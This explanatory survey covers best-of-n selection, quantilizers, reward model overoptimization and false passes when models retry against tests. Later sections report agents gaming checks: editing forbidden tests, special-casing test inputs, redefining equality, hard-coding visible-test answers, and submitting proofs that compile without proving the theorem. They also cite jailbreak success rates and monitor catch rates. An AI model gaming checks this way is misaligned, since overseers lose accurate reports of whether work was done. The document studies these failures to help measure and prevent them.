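The index page *Quantilization* dates two forum posts by Vanessa Kosoy, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* and a companion on computing exact solutions, to 12 April 2018. Kosoy keeps Taylor's unknown cost but attaches it to states, so each state has its own penalty. A policy's cost is the average penalty over the states it visits, usually with later visits counting for less. Zσ(s) is the share of visits that go to state s under the base policy σ, and Zπ(s) is the share under a new policy π. The average penalty under σ is at most 1.

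As with outputs, the worst case puts the whole penalty on the state whose share of visits has grown by the largest factor, and the expected cost then equals that factor. A *quantilal* policy therefore maximizes

average score − η · max over s of [Zπ(s) / Zσ(s)],

where η is the weight on hidden cost. The second term is the largest density ratio, calculated for visits to states instead of for outputs.

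Suppose the emergency department is always in one of three states. Under the base policy it spends 90% of its time working normally (score 0), 9% with extra doctors assessing new arrivals (score 1), and 1% with its doors closed (score 1.5). With η at 0.05, the best mix is 90% extra doctors and 10% closed doors. Both states are ten times as common as under the base policy, so the average score is 1.05 and the guaranteed result is 1.05 − 0.05 × 10, or 0.55. Keeping the doors closed all the time would score 1.5, but closed doors would be 100 times as common, so the guaranteed result would be 1.5 − 0.05 × 100, or −3.5.

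In this example the answer is an ordinary 0.1-quantilizer over states. It usually isn't so simple, because a policy can't choose its visits freely. A department has to recruit extra doctors before they can see anyone, and the time it spends recruiting counts too. Kosoy shows that if the weight on later visits falls by a constant factor at each step, some quantilal policy depends only on the current state. Such a policy may have to choose at random, which an ordinary optimal policy never needs to do. Kosoy also shows that a computer can find both the best guaranteed value, by solving a linear program, and an exact quantilal policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. This is much faster than comparing 3 × 10^17 policies one by one, but the algorithm needs to know the probabilities of moving between states in advance.

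The approach avoids the factor of n^T because it limits how often a policy visits each state over the whole run, no matter how many decisions lead there. The harms it misses depend on how much a state records. Suppose a state in the five-step plan records only the current step and the last action. A policy with a maximum ratio of 10 can make each dangerous action ten times as common. If it chooses independently at each step, all five occur together 100,000 times as often as under the base policy. The theorem still holds, but it covers only penalties assigned to individual states, and here the harm comes from the combination of actions.

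The manager could fix this by including the full history in each state. A ratio of 10 would then apply to every complete plan, as in whole-plan selection. But with 100 equally likely actions per step, there are 10 billion complete plans, so an algorithm that takes polynomial time in the number of states is no longer practical. Including only a running count of dangerous actions would also fix the problem and would require few states, but the manager would have to know which actions are dangerous.

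### Who holds which guarantee

Each of the 1,000 hospitals runs a risk of at most 0.1% when it uses best-of-100. A company that owns 20 of them has a 2% chance that at least one will adopt the harmful plan. For the provider of the model, or a health ministry responsible for all 1,000, the chance is 63%. If the hospitals do this every week for a year, they will adopt the harmful plan 52 times on average, even though the bound of 0.1% holds for every call.

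To keep the chance of any harm across one round below 1%, a provider can allow only about 1,000 draws in total. That is one draft per hospital, which rules out selection. To allow best-of-100, the provider would need a base risk of 1 in 10 million, a hundred times lower than in the example. A limit on n is therefore a poor safety rule for a shared system unless it also accounts for the number of operators and how often they use the system.

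The information needed to work out the total is also split between the hospitals and the provider. A hospital that reads all 100 of its drafts has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong, and it doesn't know how many other hospitals are sending the same request. The provider can count the requests and the drafts, but it doesn't know which drafts the hospitals chose if they run their own simulations.

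## Experiments with learned scores as n grows

The bound on hidden cost holds for any score, however bad, but whether best-of-100 will give the hospital manager better plans than best-of-10 depends on the particular score. To measure this, researchers generate a large pool of answers to each prompt and score every answer with both the proxy and a measure they trust more. For each n, they then calculate the average trusted score of the answer with the highest proxy score among n answers. They can calculate the whole curve from one pool per prompt, because the average over all subsets of size n has an exact formula. When n equals the size of the pool, there is only one subset, so the far end of the curve is based on a single answer per prompt.

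### The curve found by Gao and colleagues

Human ratings of thousands of answers per prompt would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human raters and treated its score as the true value. They compared pairs of answers, always labeling the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then used the proxies to select among answers from a GPT-3-series model with 1.2 billion parameters.

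As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and an unselected answer has an average gold score of 0, the results fit

gold score = d · (α − β · d),

where α sets the initial gain and β the later loss. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula with data up to n = 1,000. They then tested it at up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the prediction held.

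Under the formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Since KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, the score takes far more draws to fall back to zero than to reach its peak. If it peaked at n = 100, selection would need about 5 million draws to become as bad as no selection.

Larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger answering model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

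Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed error, the expected gold score would always rise with the proxy score, although part of the gain in proxy score would come from selecting lucky errors. The gold score eventually fell, so the proxies' errors must have had some other pattern.

### Carey's three games

Carey tested quantilizers in three games, each with a proxy that can be exploited. In Mountain Car, the player should reach the finish as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated robot should stay up and travel forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the ordinary game score, and the true score subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it earns points indefinitely.

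Learning algorithms trained to maximize the proxy exploited it in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished, the robot fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. All of them had high proxy scores but low true scores, and the quantilizers had higher true scores.

Plain imitation of the recorded games was harder to beat. A quantilizer trained on the top 1% of Hopper recordings did substantially better than imitation, but those trained on larger fractions did not. In the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

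The amount of data may explain some of this. The top 1% of the 3,835 Hopper recordings is 38 games, but for the 380 Video Pinball recordings it is only about four, which is very little for training a deep network. Stricter selection didn't clearly raise the proxy score in Video Pinball, so the networks had apparently failed to learn what distinguished the best recordings. The Video Pinball results are therefore weak evidence about quantilization itself.

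### Why the top ranks decide the outcome

Let Q(u) be the average true value of outputs at rank u. The winner's rank has density n · u^(n−1), so the average true value of best-of-n is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du.

*Whether or Where?* bases its analysis on this formula. At n = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of ranks about half the time. A flaw confined to those ranks can therefore ruin the result while hardly affecting a benchmark that averages over all ranks.

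The paper also derives the value of one more draw. A new candidate changes the result only if it beats the current winner, and the true value then changes by the difference in Q between their ranks. For large n, both ranks are usually within about 1/n of the top. Therefore, V(n) can fall only if Q falls somewhere, and V(n) never changes direction more often than Q does.

Suppose the true value of a hospital plan equals its rank, except that plans in the top 1% exploit a flaw in the simulation and are worth nothing.

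| n | Mean rank of the best-of-n winner | True value, best-of-n | True value, 1/n-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0 |

The flaw affects one plan in 100, but true value peaks at about n = 10. Each extra draw adds about one percentage point to the risk of picking a flawed plan, while the resulting improvement in rank shrinks as 1/n². The two effects balance when n² is about 100. If the flaw covered only the top 0.01% of plans, the peak would come at about n = 100, and a manager who stopped testing at n = 30 would have seen only improvement.

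The quantilizer's true value peaks higher than that of best-of-n, at 0.86 when q = 1/7, because it never returns a plan from the middle of the ranking. Its true value then falls faster as q shrinks. At q = 0.01, every plan it can return is flawed, whereas best-of-100 does better because it returns a plan from outside the top 1% in 37% of cases.

*Whether or Where?* proves that best-of-n can be worse than a random pick even with normally distributed errors, if the errors are largest for the worst outputs. The bad outputs' scores then vary the most, so those outputs get most of the extreme scores. In one simulation where this happened, the proxy still had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

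### How often true value falls

With current reward models, true value often does not decline at the values of n that researchers have tested. *Whether or Where?* used a public benchmark with 32 responses per prompt, in which true value is whether the response is correct. Across 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks, the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than average in only six, all on the same programming task.

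Of these six reward models, only Eurus-RM-7B clearly showed the familiar rise and fall. Its accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by n = 32. With three others, accuracy fell from the start and was down by between 7.6 and 17.1 points by n = 32. One of those three was Nemotron-340B, so a large reward model can fail in this way too.

The paper also tested larger n on mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each problem, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models saw the question and the answer, accuracy never fell by a statistically significant amount. When one of them, Tulu-3 8B, saw only the answers to 500 competition problems, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6.0 points lower at n = 256. The top-scoring 1% of answers went from 5.4 points more accurate than average to 3.1 points less accurate, as the formula for V(n) requires. The missing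 question may not be the cause, because the significant decline disappeared when the researchers masked the question but kept the usual chat format.

A curve that is still rising at the end of the pool could fall at larger n. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used much larger pools, with 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. They repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with newer models: a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct to generate the answers. They asked how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

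In this theory, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, so an operator can do no better than roughly the best of 2M draws. If true values follow a normal distribution, the best draw is about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the mean. By this formula, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take about eight trillion comparisons.

The measured peaks grew about this slowly. For the smallest proxy, with M between 600 and 300,000, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic rules fit almost equally well here, though the results for the larger proxies favour the square root. The pattern persisted when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

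More comparisons also justify a larger n. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL divergence grow with log M, which for best-of-n means letting n grow as a power of M. Their bounds place that power between 1/2 and 1.

### Finding the right n

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the *hacking threshold* as the point where true value starts to fall while the proxy score and KL divergence keep rising. It describes four possible curves for true value, which can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise then fall, or fall then rise.

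Their theorem that these four curves are the only possibilities for any bounded true reward is too strong. Suppose the top 0.01% of hospital plans in the example above were excellent, with a true value of 1, while the rest of the top 1% remained worthless. Best-of-n would reach about 0.81 at n = 10, fall to about 0.06 at n = 500 and climb to nearly 1 by n = 100,000. The list is complete only if Q changes direction at most once.

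If there is a single peak, an operator can find it from a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. The method of Khalaf and colleagues, HedgeTune, converts the proxy scores to ranks and solves

∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n · ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0,

which is the condition for V(n) to stop changing. For the original example it gives n = 9.5. The sample has to include enough outputs from the top ranks. If the manager asks experts to assess 1,000 randomly chosen plans, only about ten of them will come from the top 1%.

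HedgeTune can also tune two alternatives to best-of-n. *Soft best-of-n* picks one of the n candidates with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). It is an ordinary draw at λ = 0 and approaches best-of-n as λ grows, so an operator can generate many candidates and still select gently. *Best-of-Poisson* is best-of-n with a random n, equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, so it uses μ + 1 draws on average. When scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. No output becomes more than μ + 1 times as likely as in an ordinary draw, so the guarantee on hidden cost holds with μ + 1 in place of n.

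In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt with the small model Pythia-1.4B and scored them with a proxy reward model, a second copy of Pythia-1.4B trained on preference labels. They set the true value equal to the proxy score except in the top ranks, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true value. As expected, true value rose and then fell under both best-of-n and best-of-Poisson. When this reversal covered the top 5% of responses, tuned soft best-of-n had a 10% higher average true value than best-of-n from about n = 50.

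Their second experiment used proxies with natural flaws. They trained reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. They used these proxies to select among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, and measured the true value with a reward model trained on human preferences. With some proxies, the true value rose and then fell as selection got stronger, and tuning n, μ or λ found the peak. Other proxies disagreed with the true value at every strength of selection, so the best setting was λ = 0, which means no selection.

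Tuning also works on held-out prompts. *Whether or Where?* used half the prompts for each task to decide whether to cap n below 32, then measured accuracy on the other half. Across all 65 combinations, the cap raised accuracy by less than a percentage point, because most needed no cap. In the six with bad top ranks, it raised accuracy by 9.2 points, and a version of soft best-of-n gained almost as much. The accuracy of the top eighth of responses and the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy were both excellent predictors of where a cap would help, with no statistically significant difference between them.

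### Pessimistic selection

An operator can also distrust high scores with little evidence behind them. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) starts from the reward model's average squared error on ordinary answers, ε². Squared error is never negative, so the two-line proof for hidden cost also applies here, and the winner's average squared error under best-of-n is at most nε². Its typical error is therefore at most √n · ε. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 at n = 100 and 1 at n = 10,000, where it no longer excludes any outcome.

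A small n has the opposite risk, that none of the candidates is good. The loss from this risk shrinks roughly as C/n, where C measures how rare good answers are. If one answer in 50 is excellent and the aim is to return one of those, C is 50. Huang and colleagues prove that even when n is chosen to best balance the two risks, the loss from best-of-n can be of order ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, while the best possible method has a loss of order ε. For ε = 0.01, these values are about 0.046 and 0.01.

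InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to best-of-n, sets a threshold and returns each answer above it with a density ratio proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. This policy maximizes the average score minus a chi-squared penalty. A parameter β fixes the strength of selection, and further draws only bring the result closer to the intended distribution. For scores between 0 and 1, the density ratio stays below a limit of order 1/β however many answers the operator draws. Picking at random from the top k of m draws has the same advantage if the operator keeps k/m fixed.

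The experiments used the small model Phi-3-Mini, four reward models and three sets of test questions. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy for best-of-8,192 and the pessimistic method, compared with an unselected answer.

| Reward model | School maths (GSM8K): best-of-n / pessimistic | Maths and chemistry (MMLU): best-of-n / pessimistic | Competition maths (MATH): best-of-n / pessimistic |
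|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 / +0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | +3.3 / +3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM (2B) | +4.1 / +5.6 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +15.4 / +18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3B) | +12.1 / +12.0 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +41.7 / +41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7B) | +13.1 / +12.4 | +16.2 / +21.1 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

Even with 8,192 draws, best-of-n did better than no selection in ten of the 12 cases, and both exceptions involved the smallest reward model. The pessimistic method did better than best-of-n in eight cases, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but kept n fixed. The results are therefore better evidence that the method avoids the damage from an excessive n than that it beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

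Huang and colleagues suggest that right-or-wrong questions are an easy case for best-of-n. The ideal policy for these questions picks evenly among the correct answers, so every correct answer has the same density ratio. According to their theory, best-of-n with a suitable n is nearly optimal in that case.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that limiting the whole distribution also penalizes unusual good answers, so they adjust individual scores instead. Their method, called caution, trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the network's error on a new answer is large, that answer is probably unlike the ones it was trained on. Caution therefore subtracts the error from each answer's score and picks the answer with the highest adjusted score.

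The test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the OASST reward model and n from 1 to 512. Each entry gives the peak accuracy and then the accuracy at n = 512, both in per cent.

| Score used for selection | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH-500) | Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Familiarity only | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
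| Both | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On BigBench-Hard, the reward model at n = 512 picked a correct answer less than 2% of the time. Adding caution reduced the fall in accuracy on every test but didn't eliminate it. The paper describes the gains on school maths as rising steadily with n, but its table shows a fall of 1.5 points. On the two harder tests, combining the reward model with familiarity gave worse results than familiarity alone, even though the network had learned only from school maths problems.

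In one example from the paper, the reward model gave its highest score out of 1,000 answers to a word problem to one that was wrong. The answer was long and methodical, with numbered steps, but didn't follow the required format. With caution, it dropped to 996th place. The detector networks that reproduced the reward model's features most closely led to worse selections, probably because they also reproduced them well on unusual answers.

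Caution changes only the score, so the n-fold bound on hidden cost still applies. It might rank the harmful hospital plan lower, because a one-in-100,000 plan is likely to look unfamiliar, but it would do the same to a brilliant plan of a kind the model rarely writes.

### Selection compared with training and prompt changes

Developers can also raise a score by training the model or rewriting its prompt. Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning on the same proxies. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to produce the same gain or the same damage from over-optimization. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. KL divergence is therefore a poor scale for comparing how strongly different methods have optimized a score.

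Wahi similarly concludes, in a theoretical comparison of training, selection and prompt changes, that the most damaging method depends on where the score is wrong. The comparison includes a worked example on a small set of outputs but no new experiments on language models. A method that can move further from the original behaviour has more opportunity to find large errors in the score, but it may move in a direction where the score is accurate. Even a small change may favour an error close to ordinary behaviour.

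To tell whether best-of-n does harm, researchers have to measure whether true value itself falls, because a large gap between proxy score and true value can be harmless. If a proxy rates every answer ten points too high, for example, it still ranks them perfectly, so best-of-n does no harm.

### Rare harms disappear in the averages

All these experiments measure average quality, so they could miss rare, severe harm. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is disastrous and always gets the top score. Best-of-32 returns such an answer for 0.03% of prompts, best-of-512 for 0.5% and best-of-8,192 for 7.9%. If the test counts these answers as ordinary errors, accuracy falls by at most those amounts. Experiments with margins of error of around a percentage point could not detect the first drop and could hardly detect the second. But if a disastrous answer does 10,000 times as much harm as a correct answer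 does good, the average harm per question at n = 512 equals the good done by about 51 correct answers.

A gold reward model used as the measure of true value may have the same flaw as the proxy. For example, a more detailed simulation of the emergency department might also fail to count the patients whom staff turn away. The harmful plan would then look like an improvement on both scores.

Labelling more ordinary outputs is an inefficient way to find such flaws. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) studies how to correct an automated judge with expert labels before training a model against it. In the simplest case, the judge overrates a set of bad outputs that are rare under the base distribution, and each label corrects the judge on only one output. If there are 100 equally likely bad outputs that together have a probability of 0.1%, the paper's theorem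 implies that 70,000 labels on ordinary outputs would very probably leave some of the errors in place. If experts instead labelled outputs from a distribution that favours what training against the judge might produce, about 1,500 labels would very probably remove all the errors. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on flattery, correcting the judge with ordinary outputs left the reward hacking in place, while the paper's method reduced it.

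### No direct test of a quantilizer against best-of-n

None of these experiments compares a true quantilizer with best-of-n, because Carey didn't test best-of-n and the language model studies didn't test a quantilizer. *Whether or Where?* comes closest, though incidentally, by comparing the accuracy of the top four of 32 responses with the average accuracy. The difference is what an operator gains by picking at random from the top four. This rule approximates a 1/8-quantilizer and makes no response more than eight times as likely as it would be without selection. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the rule would have done at least as well as no selection.

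The researchers could compare best-of-10 directly with a 0.1-quantilizer without generating new responses. In any of these pools, the average true value of the top-scoring tenth of responses estimates what the quantilizer would achieve, and the researchers can already calculate the best-of-10 figure from the same responses.

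## Experiments with retries against a pass/fail check

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) showed how much retrying can help when answers are either right or wrong. They drew up to 10,000 independent answers per problem, mostly from small open models, and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer.

| Model | Task | Coverage, 1 attempt | Coverage, many attempts |
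|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | Real software issues (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B | Competitive programming (CodeContests) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | Competition maths (MATH) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |

With 250 attempts per issue, the weaker DeepSeek model solved more of SWE-bench Lite than the best system at the time, which solved 43% of issues in a single attempt. Retrying could also save money. Five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6% of issues for $10.80 in total, while one GPT-4o attempt per issue solved 24% for $39.

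Coverage measures only how often a correct answer is somewhere among the candidates. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 answers to 98.4% at 10,000, but its success rate when the final answer was chosen by majority vote or a learned score rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Brown and colleagues argue that for code and formal proofs, an automatic checker picks out the correct candidate, so higher coverage means more tasks solved.

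Counting every pass as a success is accurate only if the checker never accepts a defective candidate. On SWE-bench Lite, the same tests were used to select and grade the patch, so any defective patch that passed them counted as a success.

### False passes cap the gain

Stroebl and colleagues had models retry short Python exercises from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, until a program passed the original tests, then graded that program on a much larger set of hidden tests. Each model made at least 200 attempts per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. The weaker the model, the more often its passing programs failed the hidden tests. Many models could not have matched a single GPT-4o attempt with any number of retries.

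Much of the problem came from a minority of tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of passing programs were defective. The defects that Stroebl and colleagues examined by hand were ordinary mistakes. For example, one program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also cut off their decimals, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) likewise describes wrong programs that pass leaky tests as looking like honest attempts.

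The share of passing programs that were defective rose with the number of attempts, as the two-difficulty model of Stroebl and colleagues predicts. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradual for the Code Llama and Command models, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. If a false pass does four times as much harm as a correct program does good, the two-difficulty model implies that Llama 3.1 8B should stop after one attempt. The measured optimum was five or fewer attempts for all four language models in that comparison.

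On HumanEval, Iyengar measured a different rate: the share of defective programs that pass. This share rises with ability, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the other finding because strong models write fewer defective programs. If a strong model writes correct programs 90% of the time and 31% of its defective ones pass, about 3% of its passing programs are defective. If a weak model writes correct programs 10% of the time and 1.5% of its defective ones pass, about 12% of its passing programs are defective.

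A false-pass rate therefore depends on both the model and the tests. In an extreme case, none of the eight models in the Pythia family passed the tests for any CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts per problem. Their programs were apparently too far from correct to pass by accident. An operator who switches to a better model has to measure the rate again.

Iyengar also tested whether the formula for retries, averaged over tasks of varying difficulty, could predict results far beyond the data it was fitted to. On CodeContests, with real tests as the checker, forecasts based on 8 to 64 attempts per task were off by an average of 2.1 percentage points at up to 8,192 attempts. With real checkers, curves that assumed no false passes were off by 6 to 24 points. The formula f/(g + f) works well here because the attempts are independent and the fit allows for differences between tasks.

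### Why single tasks improve faster than averages

Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. It solves 61% of the problems within ten attempts and 82.9% within 100. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them, and 100 would leave about 2 in 100 trillion unsolved. But Iyengar found that the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the general pattern. If one attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is

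(1 − p)^k,

which shrinks exponentially. The average over tasks shrinks more slowly because the tasks still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k. The number of very hard tasks therefore controls the curve. If the density of p near zero is about C · p^(b−1), the average failure rate for large k is about

C · Γ(b) · k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function. This is a power law. With b = 1/2, for example, halving the failure rate takes four times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, so an average that follows a power law implies a supply of very hard tasks of this shape.

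They confirmed both parts on existing data. For Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, and for attempts to jailbreak leading models with 159 harmful prompts, the failure rate on each problem or prompt fell exponentially with more attempts, while the average failure rate followed a power law. Llama 3 8B was the exception, as its average resistance to jailbreaking fell faster than any power law. The attacks succeeded on every prompt within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no group of very resistant prompts to slow the decline.

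The same arithmetic applies to rare harms. Suppose hospitals send many different requests to a model, and the chance of a harmful plan is 1 in 100,000 on average. That risk could be the same for every request, or 1 request in 1,000 could carry a 1% risk while the others carry none. If a harmful plan always wins when it appears, the share of requests that end in harm is:

| Drafts per request | Risk spread evenly | Risk concentrated in 1 request in 1,000 |
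|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.063% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |

The n-fold bound holds in both columns. Concentrating the risk in a few requests lowers the average chance of harm at large n, but the hospital with the risky request has a 63% chance of harm from best-of-100. Concentration also affects how to test. If the provider draws one test draft for each of 100,000 requests, it has a 63% chance of seeing a harmful plan. If it instead draws 1,000 drafts for each of 100 requests, the chance is only about 10%, because the sample probably contains no risky request.

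Schaeffer and colleagues recommend forecasting from the distribution of single-attempt success rates rather than extending the average curve. On synthetic data, this cut the relative error in the exponent roughly tenfold. But for prompts whose success rate is too low to show up in the sample, the method uses only the number of such prompts and relies on an assumed distribution for their rates. With harms as rare as 1 in 100,000, almost every prompt would fall in this group.

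### False passes in real software

HumanEval tasks are short exercises, and larger programs are harder to test. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that 12.75% of 251 manually analyzed patches from a GPT-4-based agent were incorrect but passed the tests. Another audit, PatchDiff, examined 877 passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified. Running all the developers' tests, rather than only those the benchmark uses, exposed 68 defective patches, or 7.8%.

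*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that PatchDiff also generated new tests to compare each patch with the developers' own fix. The new tests flagged 260 patches, including 215 that the broader tests had missed. Reviewers judged 22 of 77 flagged patches incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51. If that sample is representative, between 15% and 31% of all the passing patches were defective, depending on how many of the undecided ones were incorrect.

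*SWE-Proof* (2026) went further by having an adversarial auditor write tests that the agent's patch would fail and the developers' fix would pass. The auditor succeeded against 26.8% of the patches that had passed every SWE-bench Verified test. Some of these patches may still be acceptable, since an issue can permit more than one behaviour. But if the same share applied to DeepSeek's 56% on SWE-bench Lite, only about 41% of issues would have a sound fix. The drop could be larger, because passes on later attempts are more often false.

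Adding tests helps less when they share a mistake with the code. In *Verification Trap* (2026), a model wrote the tests used to choose among 64 candidate programs. When the model worked from a false premise, raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 hardly changed how often a wrong program was chosen over a correct one. Adding judges can fail for the same reason. Iyengar found that at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to a set of maths problems. Increasing the judge calls from one to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of correct answers by 3%. On harder science questions, though, the extra calls improved precision.

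### Gaming the tests

An agent that can read the tests may also pass them on purpose without doing the task. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured this by changing tests so that they contradicted the task description. They made two such versions of each of 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 programming puzzles, and told the agents to follow the description. No correct program can pass, so g is zero and every pass is false. With one altered test value per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of the puzzles.

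Some agents edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognized the test inputs, counted how many times the test had called a function, or redefined equality so that any comparison came out true.

Allowing up to ten submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. If each submission had an independent 33% chance of cheating, the rate would have reached 98%. The difference has at least two likely causes. Agents cheat much more often on some tasks than on others, so the average rises slowly with more submissions, as coverage does. The agents could also run the tests themselves before submitting, so a single submission could already be the result of many tries.

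The false-pass rate also varied with task difficulty. Agents unexpectedly cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard tasks, perhaps because they understood the code better. A model that assumes the same f for every task would not account for this variation.

Operators can lower f considerably. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a task for human attention, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also reduced honest success. A second model that read the transcripts caught 42% to 65% of the cheating on SWE-bench tasks. Even if it catches 65%, an operator who makes about three times as many independent tries faces the original risk again, as long as f is small.

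Feedback and memory can have a much larger effect. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a way to find the hidden word instead of guessing it. Models that remembered earlier games often needed several games to discover the trick, but after using it once they almost always used it again. A false-pass rate measured in the first game would badly understate the rate in the tenth.

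### Longer searches

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 larger projects, from a small parser to an operating system kernel, in about 2,000 runs. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features as a real user would. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests differed widely. Longer searches did not close the gap between visible and hidden results, and in several settings they made the largest gaps wider.

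In one run, selection discarded the better program. Asked for a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex agent wrote a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the search, it wrote a program that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search kept it for its higher visible score. Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked alone but failed when combined.

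The paper includes an earlier study by the same group that gives rates by number of steps. Three models tried to speed up 43 pieces of code for graphics processors. The share of tasks with a gain on the visible measure but no gain in realistic use rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. If the steps had been independent and the risk the same on every task, the share would have reached 95%. Not all of these cases were cheating, since a faster component does not always make the whole system faster.

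### What a perfect checker changes

If a proof checker works properly and the statement is the intended one, f is zero. Retrying is then safe at any n, and coverage equals success. On 130 problems formalized in Lean, Llama-3-8B-Instruct proved more with 10,000 attempts per problem than GPT-4o did with one.

The checker has to test more than whether a file compiles. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 attempted 244 theorems with the Rocq proof checker's compiler as its only tool. It proved 198 correctly, but 20 other files compiled without proving the theorem. Fourteen of these used a command that accepts a claim without proof, and six redefined a type so that the statement meant something else. The researchers then added a tool that isolates the proof and allows only approved axioms.

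A flawed statement is harder to catch because every attempt works from the same statement. The AI prover Aristotle resolved Problem 124 on a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the formal statement was weaker than Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

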